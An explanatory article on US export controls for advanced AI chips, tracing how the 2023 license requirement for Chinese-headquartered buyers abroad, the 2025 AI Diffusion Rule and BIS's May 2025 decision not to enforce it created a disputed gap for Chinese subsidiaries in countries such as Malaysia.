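# The origin of the offshore Chinese subsidiary loophole in US AI chip export controls

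## How the United States licenses exports of AI chips

A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company might want to buy servers containing Blackwell chips, a generation of AI processors from the American company Nvidia. In November 2023, the United States began requiring a license for such sales because of where the parent company is headquartered. But from May 13, 2025 to May 31, 2026, it was unclear whether the seller still needed one.

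The example is invented, but some Chinese AI firms did use subsidiaries in places like Malaysia to buy advanced Nvidia chips, according to a South China Morning Post report that Tom's Hardware relayed in *US closes loophole*. What they used is popularly called a "loophole," but "the disputed gap" is a more careful name because lawyers disagree about whether the license requirement ever stopped applying.

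### Licenses, exceptions and interim final rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of most commercial goods that could also have military uses. The EAR cover shipments out of the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. If a Malaysian company received servers from a warehouse in Singapore, that would be a reexport. If it later gave them to a sister company in Malaysia, that would be an in-country transfer. Either step could require a license.

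A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The seller applies, describing the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS reviews the application under a policy published in advance. Under the 2023 chip rules, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarized them, BIS would presume approval for buyers in many of the countries on its list and presume denial for buyers in China. A license requirement could therefore mean some paperwork for a Saudi company and something close to a ban for a Chinese one. BIS also did not presume approval for companies outside China whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

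A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license if the transaction meets published conditions, though some exceptions require notice to the government. In 2023, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, under which the government takes up to 25 days to decide whether a shipment to China can go ahead without a license. Among the most powerful chips, the exception covers only those neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so it would not help the seller of Blackwell servers.

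The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has made most of its AI chip rules as interim final rules. US agencies ordinarily propose a rule, collect public comments, and only then issue the binding version. An interim final rule is binding from its effective date, and the agency takes comments and makes corrections while the rule is in force. BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) on October 17 of that year, put most of it into force on November 17, and accepted comments until December 18. Its latest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

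Some companies told BIS that its first big chip rule, in October 2022, needed a longer lead time, and one wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to stockpile equipment and parts. It disagreed that the rule was too complex but simplified some of the text. A short lead time prevents stockpiling, but it also means that complex legal text takes effect before outsiders have had a chance to find the problems in it.

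In May 2025, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce a rule that was already in the EAR. Much of the later confusion goes back to that choice, because a press release, unlike an interim or final rule, does not change the text of the regulations.

### Why US law applies to a server from Taiwan

Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips and assemble many of the servers that contain them, so a server can travel from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur without entering the United States. The EAR still apply to it because of the foreign direct product rule. This rule has several versions, which BIS compares in its table *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules* (2024). In general, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it meets two conditions. It must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a factory whose major equipment is itself such a product, and its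 destination or buyer must be within the rule's scope. Advanced chips easily meet the first condition because the factories that make them depend on American software and machinery. For the second, the version for advanced chips has covered sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world since 2023. The November 2026 rule kept a worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

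If an item is "subject to the EAR," the seller has to determine whether it needs a license by working through the rest of the rules, starting with what the item is.

### How BIS classifies chips

BIS lists sensitive goods, software and technology in the Commerce Control List, which it describes in the EAR's *Part 738*. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most important entries here are 3A090, which covers chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and components that contain those chips. BIS calls the items under these and related entries "advanced computing items".

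The entries have tiers based on two measurements. Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's computing power. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's advanced logic circuitry. BIS added the density test in 2023 to stop buyers from getting around the limits by buying a larger number of smaller chips.

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92 |
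| 3A090.b | Less powerful chips: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
| 4A090.a and .b | Computers and components that contain chips of the matching tier |
| .z paragraphs | Products from other entries on the list that also reach the 3A090 or 4A090 limits |

The .z label exists because many products belong to more than one category. Servers, for example, usually have encryption functions, and encryption has its own entries. A server covered by one of those entries, 5A992, is classified as 5A992.z if it also contains a controlled AI chip. Without the .z paragraphs, a seller who checked only the encryption entry might miss the AI chip controls.

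The formula for TPP is short:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of these operations. The formula doubles MacTOPS because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length puts the different speeds on a common scale. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their scores, and if the result differs by bit length, the highest one counts. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the 4,800 threshold with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or with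 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

Now take a Blackwell chip. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX B200, a server with eight B200 chips, gives a speed of 72 petaflops on 8-bit numbers, which is 72,000 trillion operations per second. That comes to 9,000 trillion per chip. But Nvidia's figure assumes "sparsity," a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data and so doubles its speed on paper. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, so the figure has to be halved:

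- 72,000 ÷ 8 chips = 9,000
- 9,000 ÷ 2 = 4,500
- 4,500 × 8 bits = **36,000**

The same calculation for 16-bit numbers also gives 36,000, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The B200's TPP is therefore seven and a half times the threshold for a .a item, so its density doesn't matter. It is also far above the limit BIS set in January 2026, when it agreed to consider some sales to China case by case, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's older H200.

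In the Malaysian case, the doubt was about the buyer, never about the classification of the servers.

### The country groups

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, which BIS lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Most countries in Groups A and B get easier treatment for at least some goods. The D groups are for countries of concern, and a country can be in several at once. D:1 is for national security concerns and D:4 is for missile technology. D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo and follows the State Department's embargo decisions. China, which includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, is in all three. Macau is in D:1 and D:4 but not in D:5, so the chip rules repeatedly use the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau."

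In 2023 BIS required a license to send advanced computing items to any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of friendlier countries. Israel, for instance, is in D:4 for missile technology but was exempt because it is also in A:6. Squire Patton Boggs listed 45 destinations that required a license, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

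Malaysia and Singapore were not on that list, and neither was in any D group in the August 2026 version of the table. Malaysia is in Group B, while Singapore is in both B and A:6. They are not in a D group because the D columns, part of a framework that dates from 1996, cover concerns about what a country might do with weapons or weapons technology. Their headings are national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, missile technology, and arms embargoes. None of the columns is for countries whose companies might buy computer chips and pass them on, or use them on behalf of a parent company somewhere else. Malaysia and Singapore could be acceptable destinations by all these standards and still be convenient places for a Chinese company to set up a data center. BIS did not single them out for an elevated risk of diversion until the November 2026 rule, and it had to name them individually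 because no existing group fit.

The countries in each group also change. AI chip exports to the United Arab Emirates needed a license in 2023 because the country was in the D groups, but the August 2026 table no longer lists it in any of them.

### Where an item goes and who receives it

A destination control is a license requirement that depends on the country. It is fairly simple to apply, because the seller classifies the item and looks up the country to see whether a license or an exception is necessary. For AI chips, the destination controls are in section 742.6 of the EAR. An end-user control depends on who will receive the item, and it can apply even in a country that otherwise needs no license. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the headquarters requirement began as an end-user control in section 744.23.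 The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved it to section 742.6 for .a items.

In 2023, the Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy the servers only because its parent was Chinese. Malaysia was not a controlled destination, so a locally owned company could have bought the same servers without one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, therefore warned exporters that they need to find out who owns a customer as well as where it is located.

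But ownership is harder to check than an address. A buyer may have several layers of holding companies above it, or may lie about who owns it. End-user controls therefore usually require a license only if the seller has "knowledge" of the relevant fact. The word has a broader meaning in the EAR than in everyday speech. Besides certainty, it includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence," according to the definition quoted by the law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. The government can infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard of the facts or deliberate avoidance of them. If the Malaysian buyer's invoices go to an office in Shenzhen and the seller decides not to ask why, the seller may well have "knowledge" of a Chinese parent without having seen its name. A seller who made proper checks and was fooled by forged documents probably does not.

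Where a requirement has no such condition, the seller's state of mind matters much less. Civil liability under the EAR is strict, so BIS can fine a company for shipping without a required license even if the company did not know it needed one. The fine can be as much as twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, require proof that the person broke the rules willfully. An exporter who honestly misread the regulations would thus have a good defense to a criminal charge but in principle no complete defense to a civil one, though care and good faith can reduce the fine.

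## The 2023 license requirement based on a buyer's headquarters

The first US controls on AI chips, released on October 7, 2022, were based on destination, and sellers needed a license to ship the chips to China. In January 2023 BIS added Macau because of the risk of diversion to China, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Expanded*. These destination controls did not cover Malaysia or Singapore, so they did not stop a Chinese company from setting up a subsidiary in either country, buying chips through it and running them in a local data center.

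By October 2023 BIS had concluded that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. It cited "credible open source reporting" of these purchases and of Chinese companies operating data centers outside China, but did not name the companies or estimate how many chips they had. BIS worried that Chinese companies could use these data centers to train AI models with military uses, such as guiding hypersonic weapons or carrying out cyber attacks.

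The rule that BIS published on October 25, 2023 therefore extended the destination control from China and Macau to the longer list of countries described above, to make it harder to route chips through third countries. For the rest of the world, it added a license requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered.

BIS knew that the 2023 rule still allowed a Chinese company to rent computing time from a data center that someone else owned. One commenter on the 2022 rule had warned about this. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate it, and asked cloud providers and others for suggestions.

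### The items, buyers, destinations and knowledge

The headquarters requirement is in section 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the EAR. BIS called it an "end-use control" in 2023 and an "end-user control" in its May 2026 guidance. The later name fits better because the requirement depends on who the buyer is, not on how it plans to use the chips.

The requirement covered all advanced computing items. The text names entries 3A090 and 4A090 as a whole, together with nine .z paragraphs, so a .b chip for a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia came under the same requirement as a .a chip. (BIS had forgotten to write a .b paragraph for computers in 4A090 and added it in April 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*.) The same requirement applied to both tiers until the AI Diffusion Rule separated them in January 2025.

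A buyer met the test if it or its "ultimate parent company" was headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. BIS had Chinese companies in mind, and its only example in the text is a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China. But the test also applied to companies from other D:5 countries, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Squire Patton Boggs listed 23 countries in the group at the time.

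The headquarters requirement did not apply to companies from Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, which were on the destination list but not in D:5. A Saudi company therefore needed a license for servers in Riyadh but not for the same servers in Singapore. Cyprus was in D:5 but not among the destinations that required a license. Read literally, the rule let a Singaporean company buy chips for a data center in Cyprus without a license but required a Cypriot company to get one.

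The headquarters requirement applied in every foreign country where the destination control did not. BIS defined these as all destinations outside country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and treated countries that were also in A:5 or A:6 as outside the D groups. Squire Patton Boggs's summary for clients mistakenly applied the headquarters test to the countries in the D groups. BIS's explanation of the rule states that the test applies in A:5 and A:6, the groups of friendlier countries. The requirement did not cover a Chinese company's data center in Texas, because a sale within the United States is not an export.

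Finally, under the opening paragraph of section 744.23, the seller needed a license only if, "at the time of" the export, reexport or transfer, it had "knowledge" that the item was for such a buyer. A seller who had made proper checks and learned of a Chinese parent a month after delivery would not have broken this rule, but would have needed a license for the next delivery to that buyer.

BIS wrote that it expected sellers to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business. It encouraged them to get signed statements from customers about how the goods would be used, but did not expect one from every computer user in China. The rule also added five "red flags," or warning signs that call for more checks. These concerned chip factories and supercomputers, and none covered how to find out who owned a company that wanted to buy finished AI servers.

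Under section 744.23(b), BIS can also notify a seller that sales to a named buyer need a license. A seller who has received no such notice still has to follow the general rule.

### How the two controls fitted together

The destination control, in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii), required a license for the listed countries whoever the buyer was and whatever the seller knew. The headquarters requirement covered the remaining countries, but only for some buyers. For a powerful data center chip, the combination in November 2023 looked like this:

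| Where the chip was going | Buyer with no headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Buyer with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and the other D:5 countries on the destination list | License required, denial presumed | License required, denial presumed |
| Other listed countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam | License required, approval presumed | License required, denial presumed |
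| All other foreign countries, such as Malaysia and Singapore | No license required by either control | License required if the seller had "knowledge" |

The two controls did not overlap, and they left no foreign country where a Chinese company could openly buy these chips without a license. If a country left the D groups, the headquarters requirement would automatically apply there. But a Chinese company could more easily get chips by deception in Malaysia than in Saudi Arabia, where the seller needed a license even if it believed the buyer was local, so BIS would see an application. A seller who was mistaken about the buyer's owners had no reason to apply for a license in Malaysia.

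The foreign direct product rule applied the same headquarters test to chips made abroad. It covered a transaction if a company that met this test was the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user. A Taiwanese-made server could therefore come under US law because a Chinese parent company ordered it, even if it was shipped to someone else's address.

### License reviews and exceptions

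In April 2024, BIS corrected some of the inconsistencies in the 2023 text, including one in the policy for reviewing license applications. Section 742.6 contained a presumption of denial for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but section 744.23 had none for the same company's subsidiary in Singapore, according to Akin Gump. BIS added one for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever the companies themselves were located.

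The corrected policy is more lenient for some applications. BIS presumes approval for buyers headquartered in the United States or a country in A:5 or A:6, unless a company headquartered in D:5 or Macau owns a majority of them. It reviews applications case by case for .b chips, for chips not designed or marketed for data centers, and when a foreign product outside the license requirement can perform the same function. These provisions don't help a Chinese subsidiary that wants Nvidia's best data center chips unless it can identify an equivalent foreign product.

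Section 744.23 barred exporters from using any license exception to overcome its requirements, but the text of the new exception for Notified Advanced Computing allowed them to use it for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. In April 2024 BIS resolved this contradiction in favor of the exception. BIS also clarified that the limits on exceptions apply to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, "wherever located."

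The Notified Advanced Computing exception covered .b chips but not Blackwell servers. Those servers qualified only for narrow exceptions, for purposes such as repairs, replacement parts and US government use. BIS also issued a temporary general license, valid until the end of 2025, that let companies in the listed countries keep assembling and testing these items for customers elsewhere. Companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there, could not use it.

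BIS estimated that the rule's changes to license requirements would together lead to about 200 license applications a year, compared with 3,000 notifications under the new exception.

### What "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" mean

The rule did not define either term. A company's headquarters might be where it is incorporated, where its senior executives work, or where it has most of its staff and business. These are often the same place, but a company can register in the Cayman Islands, hold board meetings in Singapore and have nearly all its staff in Shenzhen.

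The term "ultimate parent company" suggests that the seller should follow the chain of ownership to the top. The rule did not specify how large a stake makes an owner a parent, or whether control without a majority of the shares is enough. The term is singular, but BIS did not say whether a company with two equal owners has one ultimate parent, two or none.

BIS clarified the term once, saying in reply to a comment about a different control that "headquartered" includes parent entities. A seller therefore has to consider the buyer's parent as well as the buyer, but BIS did not explain how to identify the parent. The agency evidently knew that the wording needed work, because it asked the public to comment on the definition and on whether sellers could get the information they needed to apply it.

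The review policy in section 744.23 contains a clearer test, majority ownership, but this is weak evidence of what BIS meant by "ultimate parent" in the license requirement. BIS may have meant the same thing by both terms, or it may have not written "majority-owned" in the requirement because it meant something else. The review policy also covers other controls in the section, including those on chip factories in China, so its wording may have little to do with the headquarters test.

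Akin Gump pointed out that the April 2024 corrections gave no guidance on how to determine a company's headquarters or ultimate parent. The law firm expected BIS to provide some later.

### Three buyers outside China

Three hypothetical examples show where this matters. In each, a buyer wants Blackwell servers for a data center in Singapore, and the seller knows all the facts about the buyer's ownership.

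A seller needs a license to supply controlled AI chips to a Singaporean company wholly owned by a cloud provider in Shenzhen. The destination control does not apply, because Singapore is not on the list, but the headquarters requirement does. Local managers or an intermediate holding company in the Cayman Islands would make no difference, because the requirement depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Since April 2024, the seller should expect BIS to refuse the license. If the cloud provider instead rented time on servers that an unrelated Singaporean company had bought for its general business, the 2023 requirement would probably not apply.

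The rule is harder to apply to a joint venture. Suppose a Singaporean telecom company owns 70 percent of a venture headquartered in Singapore, and a Chinese company owns the other 30 percent. The natural reading is that the telecom company is the parent, so the seller needs no license. But the Chinese partner might appoint the chief executive or have a veto over the budget, and the rule contains no guidance on whether that matters. With a 50–50 split, the seller needs a license if a company can have two ultimate parents. If it can have only one, the rule provides no way to choose between the owners.

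Even with the 70–30 split, the seller would need a license if it knew that the servers were really for the Chinese partner. A cautious seller might apply even without knowing that. Under the corrected policy, BIS would presume approval, because the venture is headquartered in an A:6 country and the Chinese partner does not own a majority. A similar venture headquartered in Malaysia, which is in neither A:5 nor A:6, would not get that presumption.

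The last buyer is a company that started in Beijing and has moved its headquarters to Singapore. It has no parent company, only individual shareholders. The test depends on where a company is headquartered now, so a former headquarters in China does not meet it. The founders' nationality is also irrelevant. If the executives, the board and the main offices have all moved, the seller probably needs no license.

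Suppose a buyer has moved only its registered office and chief executive, while most of its engineers and other executives are still in Beijing. More investigation would not help the seller, because the seller lacks a definition of "headquarters," not facts about the buyer. Arguing that it had no "knowledge" of a Chinese headquarters would also be risky, since it knew every fact BIS might use to conclude that the headquarters was in China. The safer course would be to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license before shipping.

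## How the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement in January 2025

In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued a much broader control on AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to send .a items to any foreign country, whoever the buyer was. This worldwide requirement covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, and BIS removed .a items from the separate headquarters requirement.

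BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, effective January 13. Exporters did not have to comply with the changes until May 15, and the deadline for some data center security standards was January 15, 2026. BIS set the later dates to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it. But the comment period also ended on May 15, so BIS could not have answered the last comments before companies had to comply.

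### Why BIS wanted a worldwide requirement

BIS had based its earlier controls on the view that even a small number of advanced chips could help the military and intelligence services of certain countries. The new rule mainly addressed large clusters of chips in the rest of the world, which a company could use to train the most advanced AI models. BIS wanted these clusters to be in places with a low risk of theft or diversion. The rule also added a license requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

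As another part of its reasoning, BIS again cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the chips did not need a license. BIS did not say whether these purchases came before or after the headquarters requirement took effect in November 2023, so the remark is weak evidence that the requirement had failed.

BIS wrote that a worldwide requirement would let it "scrutinize any transaction that presents an elevated risk of diversion or misuse" and see where the chips were and who was using them. Those transactions would include sales by sellers who were mistaken about who owned the buyer.

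### Three groups of countries

The rule divided the world into three groups, often called tiers. The most favored group consisted of the United States and 18 allies, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. These allies included Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from the countries in this group could mostly keep buying chips for use there without a license. The least favored group consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, where BIS kept its strict policy in place.

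Most countries were in neither group. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were in this large middle tier, but so were Singapore, Poland and Switzerland. BIS would normally approve licenses for a middle-tier country until the chips it had licensed there reached a combined TPP of 790 million, a limit for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. It would then refuse further applications, though a country could get a higher limit by giving the US government security assurances. At 36,000 TPP each, the basic limit comes to about 22,000 B200 chips. The think tank CSIS, in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, gives it as around 50,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. (The other rule in that title, which BIS issued a day later, concerns chip factories.)

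### The exceptions

For .a items, the rule added three license exceptions:

- **Artificial Intelligence Authorization** was for buyers in the United States' 18 listed allies. The buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent also had to be in a listed country, so a Chinese subsidiary in Tokyo could not use it.
- **Low Processing Performance** was for small orders outside D:5 and Macau. One buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which is about 747 B200 chips.
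- **Advanced Compute Manufacturing** let private companies outside D:5 and Macau receive chips in order to develop, produce or store controlled products, but not to train AI models.

BIS excluded companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau from all three.

A data center operator that needed more chips could apply to become a "validated end user," a company that BIS approves in advance. Companies from the allied countries could get one authorization for data centers around the world if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those countries. Other companies needed a separate authorization for each country. BIS limited each of these other companies to an amount that would grow to about 5 billion TPP in each country by 2027, or some 140,000 B200s.

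The single-country authorization had oddly loose rules on location. A company could qualify if any one of its own headquarters, its parent's headquarters or its location was outside D:5 and Macau. Read literally, this let a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary apply. But the applicant and its parent also had to be free of ties to certain military and intelligence organizations and show that they did not depend on advanced chips made by Chinese companies, so few Chinese cloud providers were likely to be approved.

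### How BIS rewrote the two sections

Before the rule, one paragraph in section 742.6 contained the destination control for both .a and .b items. BIS split it in two. Paragraph (a)(6)(iii)(A) required a license to send .a items "to or within any destination worldwide." Paragraph (a)(6)(iii)(B) kept the old list of countries for .b items, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) summarized.

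BIS then removed .a items from section 744.23(a)(3)(i), which contained the headquarters requirement. The 2023 version listed 3A090 and 4A090, while the new one lists 3A090.b and 4A090.b. BIS narrowed the nine .z entries in the same way. A server in entry 5A992.z, for example, became 5A992.z.1 if it contained .a chips and 5A992.z.2 if it contained .b chips, and only 5A992.z.2 is in the new paragraph. The change is easy to miss because BIS did not state in the amendment that it was removing .a items. The amendment has only an instruction to "revise" the paragraph and the new text, so a reader has to compare the item codes in the two versions.

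The rest of the old wording remains, including the example of a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China. In BIS's online text of section 744.23, *"Supercomputer," "Advanced-Node Integrated Circuits," and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment End Use Controls*, that example now follows a list of less powerful chips and the products that contain them. The headquarters requirement also continued to cover 3A090.c, the entry for high-bandwidth memory, which is a component of advanced AI chips. BIS had begun to control this memory in December 2024.

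Here is how the two sections applied before the rule and as BIS rewrote them:

| Shipment | From November 2023 | Under the AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| .a items to China | License required by § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) | License required by § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) |
| .b items to China | License required by § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) | License required by § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(B) |
| .a items to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License required by § 744.23(a)(3)(i) if the seller had "knowledge" | License required by § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), whatever the seller knew |
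| .b items to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License required by § 744.23(a)(3)(i) if the seller had "knowledge" | License required by § 744.23(a)(3)(i)(A) if the seller had "knowledge" |

As written, the rule did not loosen the controls in any of these cases. Only the Malaysian subsidiary's .a items moved from one section to the other, and the requirement for them became stricter. The change was much bigger for a locally owned Malaysian company, which had not needed a license for .a items before and now needed either a license or an exception.

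### Why BIS removed the .a items

BIS gave no reason for the removal. In the preamble, the explanation before the legal text, it defended the worldwide requirement in detail but did not discuss section 744.23.

The likely reason is that the headquarters requirement had become redundant for .a items, since a seller already needed a license under section 742.6 to ship them to Malaysia. This would also explain why the .b items stayed. Their destination control still did not cover Malaysia, so a Chinese subsidiary there could have bought them without a license if section 744.23 had not applied. The same was true of high-bandwidth memory.

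BIS could have kept the redundancy, however. Under the opening sentence of section 744.23, the section's requirements apply "in addition to" those for items on the Commerce Control List, so both provisions could have covered the same shipment without conflict. If BIS had later stopped enforcing one, the other would still have applied.

The delayed compliance date made the removal confusing even before May 2025. The .a items left section 744.23 on January 13, but nobody had to comply with the worldwide requirement until May 15. A very literal reader might conclude that Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia could buy Blackwell servers without a license for those four months. BIS almost certainly did not intend this. It delayed compliance with "the changes made in this rule," which most naturally means that exporters had to follow the earlier rules in the meantime, even though those rules were no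 longer in the current text of the EAR.

### From "knowledge" to strict liability

Unlike section 744.23, the worldwide requirement in section 742.6 has no "knowledge" condition. Since civil liability under the EAR is strict, a seller of .a items could now break the rules without knowing anything about the buyer's owners.

Suppose a Malaysian company uses forged documents to hide its parent in Shenzhen. Under the 2023 requirement, a seller who made proper checks and was fooled did nothing wrong by shipping without a license. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the seller would have needed a license or a valid exception even if the documents had been genuine, because the requirement also covered locally owned companies.

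This made the seller's job easier in one way. In the earlier example of a company that had only partly moved from Beijing to Singapore, the seller no longer had to work out where the headquarters was before applying. It could describe the company in its application and let BIS decide.

But the seller still had to know where a buyer and its parent were headquartered before using an exception. For example, an order for 80 eight-chip B200 servers comes to about 23 million TPP, which is small enough for the Low Processing Performance exception. The seller had to get a signed statement that the buyer would stay within its annual limit and would not pass the servers to prohibited users. BIS's prescribed wording did not include where the buyer or its parent was headquartered. If the buyer turned out to have a Chinese parent, the exception did not apply, and the seller had shipped without a required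 license. The rule made no allowance for an honest mistake, so a careful seller would have asked for proof of ownership anyway. CSIS also doubted that BIS could check buyers' own figures for the chips they had already received.

BIS made a similar change to the foreign direct product rule, which brings servers made in Taiwan under US law. BIS kept that rule's own "knowledge" condition but extended the rule to items going to "any location worldwide." The rule therefore applied as long as the seller knew the server was going to some destination, whichever it was.

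### What was left of the headquarters test for .a items

A buyer's headquarters still mattered for .a items in several parts of the rule. The three new exceptions excluded companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, as did most of the older ones. BIS also kept its presumption of denial for these companies, wherever they were located, and moved the presumption for .a items into the new review policy in section 742.6.

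Under that policy, BIS presumes denial for a company with a Chinese parent, but it also presumes approval for shipments to an allied country such as Japan. Both presumptions cover a Chinese company's data center in Tokyo. BIS did not state which one applies, though it probably meant denial, since it kept such companies out of the exceptions.

None of these provisions requires a license. A presumption of denial matters only after someone has applied for a license, and a limit on an exception matters only if the item already needs one. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS said the rule had "transferred" the headquarters requirement into section 742.6. That word is a little misleading, because the paragraph that requires a license for .a items does not mention headquarters or parent companies. It covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia only because it covers every buyer there, including a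 Malaysian university.

Under the 2023 rules, BIS could have stopped enforcing the destination control while still enforcing the headquarters requirement, because they were in different sections. After January 2025, the headquarters requirement for .a items was no longer written separately. When BIS announced two days before the compliance date that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the regulations still contained a separate license requirement for .b chips going to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia, but not for Blackwell servers.

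## What the Commerce Department announced in May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's short press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), gave two main reasons. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with the dozens of countries in the rule's middle tier by "downgrading them to second-tier status."

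Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had told the agency's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and promised a replacement rule "in the future." It did not give a date for either or describe the replacement.

President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, several media outlets noticed the timing because the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership to build a giant AI campus that would reportedly need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put the Emirates in the middle tier, with a basic limit of about 22,000 B200 chips through 2027.

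There are two versions of the press release. On the web page, dated May 13, the department "announced" a rescission. In a linked PDF, dated May 12, it "initiated" one. "Initiated" is more accurate, since the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and gives legal opinions for Congress, pointed out the difference a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS edited the release at least once in its first week. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) has a May 16 note about an updated version. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reported that BIS also deleted a line that using certain Huawei chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls.

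The department did not explain in either version which rules sellers should follow from May 15. The omission mattered because the AI Diffusion Rule was a set of many amendments to the EAR. Most added provisions, such as the worldwide license requirement, but one removed .a items from the older headquarters requirement in section 744.23. An official told "not to enforce" the rule could disregard all the amendments, including that removal, or only the new burdens on exporters. The department did not mention the headquarters requirement or say whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country like Malaysia still needed a license.

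### The guidance on diversion, AI training and Huawei chips

BIS issued three guidance documents with the press release. They are not regulations, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) told clients that they give exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement. A company that ignores a published warning will have trouble arguing that it was unaware of the risk.

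The longest of the three, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is a checklist of eleven red flags and seven recommended checks for sellers who want to avoid supplying smugglers. BIS told sellers to check a new customer's ownership, including whether the customer or its ultimate parent had a headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The red flags included a seller being unable to find this out, a customer refusing to disclose it, and a cloud provider being unable to confirm that its own users were headquartered outside China. This was useful new advice, because the 2023 rule had no red flag about ownership.

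Elsewhere in the same guidance, BIS described the license requirement only by destination. It recommended that sellers notify customers that the chips would need a license if they went to a country covered by the 2023 destination control. The regulations still required a license worldwide for the items in question, .a items and products containing them, so BIS had evidently gone back to the older list of countries. It did not add that a Chinese-headquartered buyer in any other country would need a license too. A seller in Malaysia could therefore learn from the guidance that it should look for a Chinese parent, but not whether finding one meant it had to apply for a license or just check more carefully that the servers would stay in Malaysia.

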